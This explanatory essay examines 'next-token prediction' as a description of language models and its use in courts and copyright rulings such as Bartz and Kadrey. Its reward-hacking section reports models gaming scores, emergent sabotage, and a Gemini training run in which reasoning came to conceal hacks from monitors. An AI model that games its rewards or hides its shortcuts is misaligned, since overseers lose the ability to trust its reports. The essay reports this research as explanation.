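# "Just next-token prediction": how a description of language models has been used in courts, regulation and legislation

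## How language models are trained, and what "next-token prediction" describes

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates which piece of text, or token, is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train the models first and longest on this task, which is called next-token prediction. Lawyers, judges, regulators and legislators often describe the whole technology in terms of it, as statistics, autocomplete or software that only predicts the next word. Such descriptions are deflationary, meaning that they present a language model as nothing more than the thing named. Defendants in legal disputes have used them to argue that a model does not copy books or assert facts about people, and their opponents have used them to argue against legal protection for a chatbot's output.

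Whether those inferences hold depends on what happens between the training text and the words on a user's screen.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *ChatGPT, AI Large Language Models, and Law* (Surden, 2024), an explanation for lawyers, gives the example of "computer", which a model might split into "com", "put" and "ter". The list of tokens a model can use is its vocabulary. According to Surden, the models behind ChatGPT at the time had vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

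Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one. *The Shape of Math To Come*, by the mathematician Kontorovich (2025), illustrates this with a page of a Harry Potter novel that breaks off just as Harry does not know how to do something. A model might give 20% to "destroy", 7% to "find" and 0.003% to "sandwich" (the figures are made up). The model outputs only these probabilities, and other software uses them to pick the next token.

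### Pretraining and the loss

The probabilities depend on billions of numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters. These start out random, so an untrained model gives "tree" about the same probability as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the weights. The training software takes an existing document, hides the next word, has the model compute its distribution and compares the result with the word the author wrote. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the document already contains the correct word, so developers could train on a large part of the internet.

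The comparison produces a number, the loss. For next-token prediction the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

The technical name is cross-entropy. In general, cross-entropy compares two distributions, q from the data and p from the model, using the formula −Σ q(x) ln p(x). *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that only one token came next in the training text, so q is one for that token and zero for all the others, and only that token's term remains in the sum.

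Suppose that each word is one token and that the next word is "Paris". A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. At 0.01 the loss is 4.61, and at certainty it is zero. As a baseline, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each token gets a probability of 0.00003125, and the loss is about 10.4. Once the loss is calculated, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered it. If the shift raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.02, the loss falls from 4.61 to 3.91, and the combined probability of the other words falls by 0.01. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that the loss contains no separate penalty for those words; their combined probability falls only because the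 total has to stay at one.

The training loss has no term for truth. Training on a document that gives the capital of France as Lyon raises the probability the model assigns to "Lyon", just as a correct document raises the probability of "Paris". The model ends up assigning "Paris" the higher probability because far more documents give that answer.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. For example, if a model that has read "A" gives "dog" a probability of 0.02, then "barks" 0.1 and "loudly" 0.25, the continuation "dog barks loudly" has a probability of 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so the three losses, 3.91, 2.30 and 1.39, add up to 7.60, which is minus the logarithm of 0.0005. Lowering the total loss across tokens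 is therefore the same as making the training texts as a whole more probable, which is how *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) defines the training objective.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. A passage of a thousand tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of about 0.00004, and the figure for ordinary prose of that length is lower by hundreds of orders of magnitude. A high probability for a long and distinctive passage is therefore a sign of memorisation, which means that the model's weights encode a training text. Copyright litigants disagree about memorisation.

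No model can reduce the loss on real text to zero, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) measures success by how close a model comes to the lowest achievable loss. At that minimum, the model's probabilities would match those of the training text. Language models can also be trained on objectives other than next-token prediction. Some older models learned to fill in blanks in the middle of a sentence, and *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) presents an objective under which a model predicts several tokens at once.

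### Post-training

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents rather than answering people. According to Surden, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, wrote surprisingly good poems and news articles but routinely gave nonsensical answers to simple questions. Post-training turned such models into assistants.

Post-training usually begins with instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model on a curated set of instructions with good answers. The loss is normally the same as in pretraining, and only the texts differ. Reinforcement learning differs more from pretraining. The model writes an answer, the answer receives a score, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score may reflect which answers human raters preferred, or whether a program ran or a calculation was correct. The model still outputs token probabilities, but the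 training no longer aims to match text that somebody wrote.

Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that both post-training methods alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, contrary to the common view of post-training as a filter on top of an unchanged model. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In DeepSeek's own app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But part of the censorship is in the weights, and outside groups who wanted to remove it had to retrain or edit the model.

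*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* calls pretraining the majority of the training process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, found that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when a model is used, for instance to generate intermediate steps before a final answer. Pretraining therefore still makes up most of the training process, but it accounts for a shrinking share of the improvement from one year's systems to the next.

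### From a distribution to a product

After training, software turns the model's probabilities into text, a step called decoding. It can always take the most probable token, which according to Kontorovich tends to produce stilted prose, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature allows a compromise between the two. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the software squares all the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the odds of "destroy" over "find" from about three to one to about eight to one. The software then appends the chosen token to the text, feeds the result back into the model and repeats the process until it draws a special token that means "stop". Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers, and a litigant who exhibits a single answer is showing the court only one of them.

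The deployed system, meaning the product people use, typically combines the model with instructions the user does not see, filters on inputs and outputs, a search function, stored information about the user, and tools. The surrounding software can treat some of the model's output as commands, such as a database query, run them, and add the results to the text the model continues from. Each call to the model is still next-token prediction, but the system as a whole can make decisions and act on them.

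These parts measurably affect accuracy. Lin reports that adding search results to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA, a test of factual questions, by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent over the same model without them. Lin also cites GeneGPT, a system with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The second comparison is weaker evidence because the models differed as well as the tools. Both results concern systems that are now old, but the FreshQA figures show that two products with identical weights can differ widely in accuracy.

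"Next-token prediction" can refer to a training objective or to the way a model produces its output, one token at a time. Both meanings apply in pretraining, but later training can use a different objective, and then only the second applies.

| Stage | What happens | Does "next-token prediction" describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Weights change to lower the loss on existing text | Yes, both the objective and the output |
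| Instruction tuning | Usually the same loss, on chosen examples | Yes, but the phrase omits who chose the examples and why |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights change to raise the scores of answers | Only the form of the output |
| Decoding | Software picks a token from the distribution | No |
| Deployed system | Instructions, filters, search, tools and memory surround the model | Only each single call to the model |

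### Lin's four distinctions

Lin, a psychologist, argues that most misconceptions about language models conflate two distinct things, and proposes four distinctions to correct them. The first is between the training regime and the deployed system. Inferring what a product can do from the pretraining objective ignores everything in the lower rows of the table.

A model's learned distribution is distinct from any particular sample drawn from it, and the same weights can produce different text under different settings. This bears on claims that models can only produce bland averages. According to Lin, blandness usually results from a developer's choices, such as a low temperature.

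Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory by where the information is held. Parametric memory is encoded in the weights as a lossy compression of the training data, and it stays fixed while people use the model. Contextual memory is the text currently in front of the model, including the conversation so far. External memory consists of logs, user profiles and documents that the product stores elsewhere and inserts when needed. This is perhaps the most practical of the distinctions for a lawyer, because chat logs and weights are stored separately, and deleting the logs or retraining the model changes only one of them.

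Finally, Lin distinguishes competence at tasks from agency. A system may summarise contracts reliably without having beliefs or intentions, so each has to be established separately. Lin is less convincing here, stating without qualification that current systems have no human-like understanding, unified beliefs or consciousness, but conceding in the conclusion that the framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand or have agency. The distinction is still useful because a court can test a system's competence without first resolving those philosophical questions.

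### Where the slogans came from

Autocomplete is the feature on phones and in search boxes that suggests how a phrase might continue. Comparing language models to it fits the task, since both rank possible continuations. Lin lists "glorified autocomplete" among the ready-made slogans about language models, without attributing it to anyone.

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* defined language models as systems trained to predict strings of text, and traced the idea to Claude Shannon in 1949. Most of the paper concerns the energy that training consumes, the biases in huge, undocumented collections of web text, and the harm that follows when readers take synthetic text for somebody's considered words. The parrot appears in a single sentence, which describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching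 together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability and "without any reference to meaning". In a footnote of some legal interest, Bender, Gebru and colleagues suggested that one way to tell whether a system has communicative intent is to ask whether it, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces.

In an October 2024 interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender explained that the phrase "stochastic parrot" came from the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, and that "stochastic" meant the repetition is random and so not verbatim. She said that in late 2020 she and her co-authors thought this part of their paper was open to criticism, because people then used language models mostly inside other systems. In transcription software, for instance, a language model ranked possible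 wordings of a recording, but the information came from the speaker. Bender complained that people invested in AI later caricatured the argument, took the phrase as an insult to the machines and then used it against other people.

Lin argues that such phrases mislead once they lose their original scope, which is only partly true of "stochastic parrot". Later uses of the phrase dropped the environmental and social critique, but the sweeping claim about meaning was already in the 2021 paper. The paper held that no actual language understanding takes place in such models, because their training data contains only the form of language. It also cited tests on which models did well only until researchers removed accidental clues from the questions, but short versions of the argument repeat the claim without this evidence.

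Later restatements were narrower. An early response, *mapping latent spaces*, added "merely" before the stitching clause, although it aimed to reassure historians that they could still find meaning in such text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gave the core claim as "are trained solely to predict the next word", referring to language models, and then argued against it. "Solely" was inaccurate for ChatGPT, which had also been trained with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning before its release.

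Lin argues that the phrase also underlies a policy of the Association for Psychological Science, which warns authors that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". The warning is correct about what can happen, but Lin objects that it invites readers to judge reliability by the kind of machine rather than by which tools the system had and how someone checked the result. In legal writing, Surden asks how ChatGPT can answer so capably if "all it does is predict the next most likely word", then describes the post-training that the phrase leaves out.

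Judges and legislators seldom get the longer explanation. They typically get a sentence about the training objective, in a brief or at a hearing, and have to decide from it whether a model holds a copy, states a fact or speaks. What can they learn about the system from its training objective?

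## Does the training objective tell us how a system behaves?

Lawyers who describe a language model as a next-token predictor usually want a court to conclude something about copying, assertion or speech. The description mentions none of these, so the conclusion depends on further premises. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers trained the model to predict the next token.
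2. A system that developers trained in this way does only what that description suggests, such as tracking which words tend to follow which.
3. The legal category in question turns on what the system does.
4. Therefore the category applies to the system, or does not apply.

Opposing parties can both accept premise 1. A developer may argue that a model trained to predict tokens learns only statistics about books and so holds no copies of them, while a novelist's lawyer may argue that the same model only recombines other people's sentences. They disagree about premise 2, which can be tested because it is a claim about how machines behave.

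Premise 3 is a legal claim, and whether it is true depends on the category. Defamation, for example, depends largely on how a reasonable reader would understand the words, and a reader sees only the output. Even where a category does depend on the system's behaviour, the conclusion follows only if the description shows whether the category applies. Token prediction does not rule out reproduction, since a model that gives each next word of a novel a probability close to one can output the novel.

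### What "trained to predict" leaves open

Premise 1 is accurate for pretraining but incomplete for a finished product, as Lin's distinction between the training regime and the deployed system implies. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also separates two procedures that are both called "prediction". In training, the model predicts each token from the actual preceding text, whereas in use it continues its own earlier output. Suppose a chatbot begins an answer about a lawsuit with the wrong year. It must then continue a text that contains the error, and probably nothing in the training data resembles that text. Someone who knows only the training procedure cannot tell whether the chatbot will correct the mistake or build on it.

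The word "just" adds the claim that predicting tokens is all a language model does. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) accepts that language models are next-token predictors, because the task and the mathematical rewards and punishments in training concern tokens. But someone who reduces everything a model does to predicting tokens could go further and say that it only crunches numbers and does not even predict words. Both descriptions are true at some level, and neither shows that a higher-level description, such as "summarises contracts", is false. The paper also distinguishes "just a next-token predictor" from "stochastic parrot". The first implies the second only if a system that predicts words in this way must be insensitive to meaning.

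### The argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued for something close to that entailment. They held that no amount of training on form alone could teach a system meaning. Form is the text itself, and meaning is a relation between the text and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to convey. In their best-known illustration, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus, which has never encountered a stick or a bear, has no useful answer.

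If the argument is sound, no test result could overturn it, because it concerns what anyone could learn from text in principle. It depends on the claim that meaning requires contact with the things words refer to. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) rejects that claim, drawing on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything people say and write. On this view, most words get their meaning from their relations to other words, although a few have to serve as undefined starting points, like axioms in mathematics. A model can then use "justice" correctly by learning how it relates to "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other terms. Borchmann considers it irrelevant whether the model understands as humans do, and compares it to a calculator, which people find useful without asking whether it understands "1+2".

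This reply replaces Bender and Koller's standard rather than meeting it. The replacement seems right for many legal purposes. If a chatbot falsely accuses a named accountant of fraud, the harm to their reputation does not depend on whether the chatbot understood "fraud". The original argument also covers only systems trained solely on form, which may not include current products. Reinforcement learning that scores a program by whether it runs uses information about what the program does, and it would take a separate argument to show that this still counts as form.

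### Hallucination: a case where the objective did predict behaviour

The best scientific support for inferring a system's behaviour from its training objective comes from research on hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

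Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, derived such errors from the mathematics of pretraining. Their proof compares producing an answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random. A language model can act as the judge if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a lower bound:

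error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training text.

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each date gets 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects the correct date along with the wrong ones and misclassifies half of the test. Since δ is zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also how often a random date is wrong.

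Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss. When δ is small, errors on facts that follow no pattern are unavoidable, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Their reasoning builds on an estimator of Alan Turing's that uses the share of items seen only once to infer how much remains unseen.

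A lawyer who argues "it was trained to match text, so expect it to invent facts" therefore has good support, at least for models before post-training. But the argument does not depend on predicting one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues prove the bound for any method that fits a model to the distribution of a body of text, and they consider the autocomplete view, statistically, no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. *Innovation* (2026), which continues this line of theory, notes that the training text alone does not show how much a model hallucinates.

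Post-training complicates the prediction further. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate, since a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions it covers and otherwise output "I don't know". They attribute the persistence of hallucination in finished products partly to how developers grade models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. On a test that gives no credit, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold and deducting points for errors. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same guess scores −8 on average.

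How much each cause contributes is unsettled. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess but do not measure their effects separately. Their relative contribution could matter in a negligence case, because developers choose the grading scheme that creates the incentive.

### One description, very different systems

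In 1948 Claude Shannon produced text by next-word prediction using only books. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes how he opened a random book at a random page, read until he found the current word and wrote down the word that followed it. Repeating this produced a passage that begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Each word follows plausibly from the one before, but the passage as a whole is meaningless.

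Williamson, a mathematician, also lists open problems that AI systems solved in 2026, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about networks, and the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the motion of fluids. OpenAI released a proof of the first in July and a solution to the second in September. The language models in such systems also generate text by computing probabilities for the next token. Because that description fits both Shannon's bookshelf and a system that proves theorems, a court cannot use it to determine which of the two it is dealing with.

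Systems that predict the next word differ in how much of the preceding text they use, and how they use it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, which dominated in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the two before it. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". It can use only "out of" in both cases, so across the two sentences it must be wrong at least half the time. This failure comes from the two-word window, since a modern model has the same task of predicting the next word but can use the whole sentence.

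A second weakness of word counts is that most reasonable sequences of words have never occurred. Williamson gives the example "tickled an echidna", which a Google search did not find anywhere on the internet. According to Borchmann, a model based on word counts treats words as unrelated symbols, so it misses the similarity between "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs". Language models represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers adjusted to the context, so what a model learns from one sentence can carry over to similar ones.

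Predicting text accurately can also require knowledge of its subject. Williamson hides one symbol in a proof from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry. A layperson could hardly guess it, and a mathematician who sees only the paragraph can tell that it names a point but not which one. Someone who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain of the answer. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". The example does not support so strong a conclusion, because a model that had memorised the textbook would also fill in the symbol. Memorisation would not explain success on a new proof, where the model would need some way of following the argument.

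*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a theoretical result. It proves that minimising the next-token loss is enough to make a model's text statistically indistinguishable from the training text, without separate training against procedures for telling the two apart. A model trained one token at a time can therefore produce text that is coherent over longer stretches. The theorem concerns resemblance to the training text, not truth. A model that satisfies it can still hallucinate a birthday, because a procedure with no birthday records cannot tell a false date from a true one.

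Even knowing how well a model does at its objective is of limited help. The loss falls predictably as developers add parameters and data, following the approximate formula

L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, L∞ is the lowest achievable loss and the remaining letters are constants. Williamson calls such laws reliable for the loss, but says that which questions a model can answer correctly remains a subtle matter.

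### Evidence from inside the models

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a model while it runs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and the researchers found activity corresponding to that word before the model had produced the line's first word. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". The model still produced its output one token at a time, but it had represented the last word of the line in advance and chosen the earlier words to fit. This planning contradicts a reading of premise 2 on which the model computes nothing beyond the next word.

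There is similar evidence for abstract representations. Williamson cites a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. To do so, the network in effect discovered the Fourier transform, a standard mathematical technique. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model trying to prove an inequality that has no proof. An internal representation that the researchers labelled "desperate" rose as the model repeatedly failed and dropped sharply when it settled on a trivial shortcut. The label is the researchers' interpretation, and the sequence does not establish that the representation caused the shortcut or that the model felt anything. It does suggest that models contain states that a description in terms of word frequencies would miss.

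### Tests with invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used models' outputs to test a strong version of the parrot hypothesis, which holds that surface patterns, such as which tokens occur together, ultimately explain everything a model does. They described invented languages in plain English, gave no sample outputs, and designed the rules so that correct answers would look wrong by the standards of ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a version of Llama without post-training, and Qwen both with and without step-by-step "thinking", running each rule 50 times per set-up.

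One group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. Models wrote an ordinary story without the pairs in the prompt, an ordinary story with the pairs in the prompt, or a story in a new language built from the pairs. If models only repeat what is in their prompts, the last two conditions should give similar results.

| Set-up | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, pairs in the prompt | Story in the new language |
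|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, no thinking | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, thinking | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

The figures are median shares of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the raw output. Qwen's thinking version scores low because its raw output includes its English reasoning. Without that reasoning, the share in the new language is 62.9%. Seeing the pairs had some effect on every model, but being told to use them had a far larger effect in every set-up except the one with Llama, where Zimmerman and colleagues could not reliably distinguish the two conditions.

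In a second group of tasks, models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning, the measured similarity between paired verbs fell in all five set-ups. This change went against the usual pattern in English, where related words tend to appear near each other.

The hardest tasks were translations with fixed answers. One combined about 17 constraints and required output in numbers and punctuation marks that did not appear in the prompt. Qwen with thinking had a median similarity to the answer of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, and was occasionally exactly right. GPT-4o had a median of 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero. To check whether the models could have seen the tasks before, the team searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases from the tasks and found only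 one, in unrelated contexts.

These results count strongly against the hypothesis for the better models. They are weaker evidence against it for a system trained only on next-token prediction, although Zimmerman and colleagues extend their conclusion to such systems. Llama was the closest to such a system, and it gave the least evidence of following the rules. It beat the controls on the easier translation task, but those controls were random strings, which are easy to beat. The experiment therefore leaves open how much of the ability comes from post-training. Zimmerman and colleagues are otherwise cautious. They do not claim to have shown reasoning or human-like understanding, and they think that familiar wording still constrains what the models produce.

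### Other objectives are no safer a guide

Premise 2 would be more accurate if it described the whole training process, including post-training, but post-training objectives do not determine how a system behaves either.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (which includes instruction tuning), not from reinforcement learning. The finding surprised the team, which warned against extending it to other model families. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same objective as pretraining, so the finding suggests that developers can substantially change a model's behavior by choosing different training texts, without changing the objective.

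Reinforcement learning has a version of this problem called reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring to earn a high score without doing the intended task. For instance, a coding model might write a program that works only on the tests it has to pass. An earlier experiment at Anthropic found that models trained in settings that allowed reward hacking also misbehaved in other ways, such as sabotage. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the work with openly available models. These models consistently hacked their rewards, but showed the wider misbehaviour in only some tests. When training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the model unexpectedly learned to hack while its written reasoning described a genuine attempt at the task.

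Google reported something similar in October 2026 in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty on shortcuts, or hacks, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the intermediate text it produces before an answer. Over the course of training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which points to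 the penalty as the cause.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode is also a warning for regulators, because an inspector who knew only that the developer penalised shortcuts would have expected fewer of them, and reading the model's reasoning would have seemed to confirm this. Only examining the solutions revealed the increase. One small run cannot show how common this is in commercial models, but it is enough to refute a general rule that a system does what its training rewards.

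### Four questions about a ruling or a law

Premise 2 does not hold as a general rule, but particular inferences from a training objective, such as the one about hallucination, can be sound. Legal uses of the description therefore need checking one at a time, and four questions help with this.

1. *What did the court, agency or legislature say about the mechanism?* A sentence about pretraining may be correct and still omit post-training, search or filters. Words such as "only" and "merely" add a claim that the training objective cannot support by itself.
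2. *What did it infer?* "The model predicts tokens" might lead to "it contains no copies", "it asserts nothing" or "it has no rights", and each of these needs its own connecting argument.
3. *What behavioural evidence was available?* Depending on the dispute, this could be attempts to extract training texts, chat logs, accuracy tests or reports of incidents involving AI agents. A court that disregarded such evidence is in a different position from one to which neither party offered any.
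4. *Would the result have stood without the description?* One can delete the sentence about prediction and read what remains. If a statutory definition or the claimant's failure to show damage was enough to decide the case, the ruling is poor authority for any view about what language models do.

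## Copyright: whether training only extracts statistics

Copyright covers an author's expression, meaning the choice and order of words, but not facts, ideas or the rules of grammar. Developers copied millions of books and articles to pretrain language models, mostly without asking, and authors and publishers in the United States have sued several of these developers. The developers answer that training takes only statistical patterns from the texts and that nobody owns them.

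### Fair use and non-expressive use

Developers make this argument under the doctrine of fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the first factor, a use is transformative if it adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character, instead of replacing the original. A more transformative use improves the defendant's chances. The defendant must prove fair use.

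The law professor Matthew Sag applied the doctrine to machines in a 2009 article, *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology*. Software has to copy a text to analyse it, but it need not show the author's words to anyone. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, states that technical copying does not supersede the original if it does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience, and that such copying, usually called non-expressive use, is fair use unless it causes significant harm in the market.

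Sag finds the principle in a line of cases about older technologies. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a games company copied Sega's code to get at its functional parts. In *iParadigms* (2009), a plagiarism detector stored students' essays for comparison, and in *HathiTrust* (2014), libraries made scanned books searchable. In *Google Books* (2015), Google had scanned millions of books without permission and let anyone search them and see three-line snippets around the search term. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial judges in New York, held that this was fair use, even though the plaintiffs had pieced together 16% of a book from snippets. The court also held that authors do not control information about their books, such as word frequencies and syntactic patterns. For example, someone could learn from the scans that novelists began to use a word more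 often after 1950, without reading any of the novels.

To apply this principle, a judge has to find out whether the author's expression reached anyone and whether the copying did significant harm in the market, but not how the machine works.

### The 2023 filings and the Copyright Office's answer

In August 2023 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, invited comments on generative AI. Anthropic replied that it copies training text to analyse it statistically. It described the copying as an intermediate step that extracts elements copyright cannot protect, and the use as non-expressive. Google compared training to reading a book and learning the facts and ideas in it, and said training would raise no copyright question if computers could do it without making copies. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since people do not normally read a novel by computing statistics about it,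 but both imply that the developer took nothing an author owns.

The Office rejected this reasoning in a May 2025 report. It argued that developers train language models on passages that can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, and that the models absorb how writers select and arrange words across sentences, paragraphs and whole documents. The Office called this "the essence of linguistic expression". It said the training could not fairly be called non-expressive if the developer then uses the model to generate expressive text. It also rejected the comparison with human learning, because fair use does not allow a student to copy all the books in a library to learn from them.

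The Office's objection shows that the word "statistics" is ambiguous. How often a novel contains the word "whale" is a statistic, and so is the probability of each word given the ten words before it. The same ten words rarely occur in sequence twice in one novel, so a complete table of those probabilities would contain nearly all of the novel. Statistics about a text can therefore range from facts that nobody owns to the text itself, and a judge who knows only that training extracts statistics does not know which kind a model has extracted.

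The Office expected that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, to a degree that depends on what the developer does with the model. It did not conclude that training is generally unlawful, but it warned that AI output could dilute the markets for the kinds of works in the training data. The White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, the day after the report appeared, and she was still challenging her removal in September 2026.

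### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the training of language models within three days of each other in June 2025. Both found for the developer on training, but for quite different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the books Anthropic had used to train Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup described training as mapping statistical relationships between fragments of text, but he did not conclude from this that Anthropic had used nothing expressive. He accepted for the purposes of the ruling that the models retained compressed copies of the books. He also found that Anthropic had chosen the books for their expressive qualities, and he counted the second fair use factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, against the company.

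Alsup nevertheless called the training use "spectacularly" transformative, comparing the model to an aspiring writer who reads books in order to write something different. He thought it would be unthinkable to charge people each time they drew on a book they had read. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave infringing text to its users, so he considered only the training. When they objected that Claude would produce competing books, he replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect. However, he treated Anthropic's keeping of pirated copies in a permanent general-purpose library as a separate use, and held that it was not fair use. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion.

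In *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued over Meta's Llama models, Judge Vince Chhabria took nearly the opposite view of the comparison with a reader. He described how a model learns by predicting missing words, billions or trillions of times over, and observed that people don't read books this way. He still had no doubt that Meta's use was highly transformative. The authors wrote their books for people to read, whereas Meta was building a tool that can edit an email, translate a passage or write a sketch.

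Meta also relied on the statistical description under the second fair use factor, arguing that it had copied the books for their functional elements and not for their creative expression. Chhabria used the same description to reject this argument. He reasoned that a model that learns statistics about word order, word choice and syntax is learning from writers' expression, because these are the means by which people express their ideas. On this point he agreed with the Copyright Office.

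Chhabria's main concern was the fourth factor. A model can help one person produce countless books that compete with human authors for readers without copying anyone's sentences. He called this market dilution and expected it to defeat the fair-use defence in many cases. He also criticised Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, since a child who learns to write cannot flood a market. Meta won only because the thirteen authors had hardly argued the point and offered no meaningful evidence for it. Contreras (2026), a law professor, included the ruling in a table of cases and summarised its view of training as "usually not fair use", with an exception for Meta "due to poor lawyering".

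Neither result depended on the description of the mechanism. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* would have lost on training under any account of what a model does with a book, as long as no infringing output reached users and competition from new works did not count as harm. In *Kadrey*, better evidence about book sales might have reversed the outcome even if the paragraph on word prediction had stayed the same.

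### Ross: a system that learned patterns and lost

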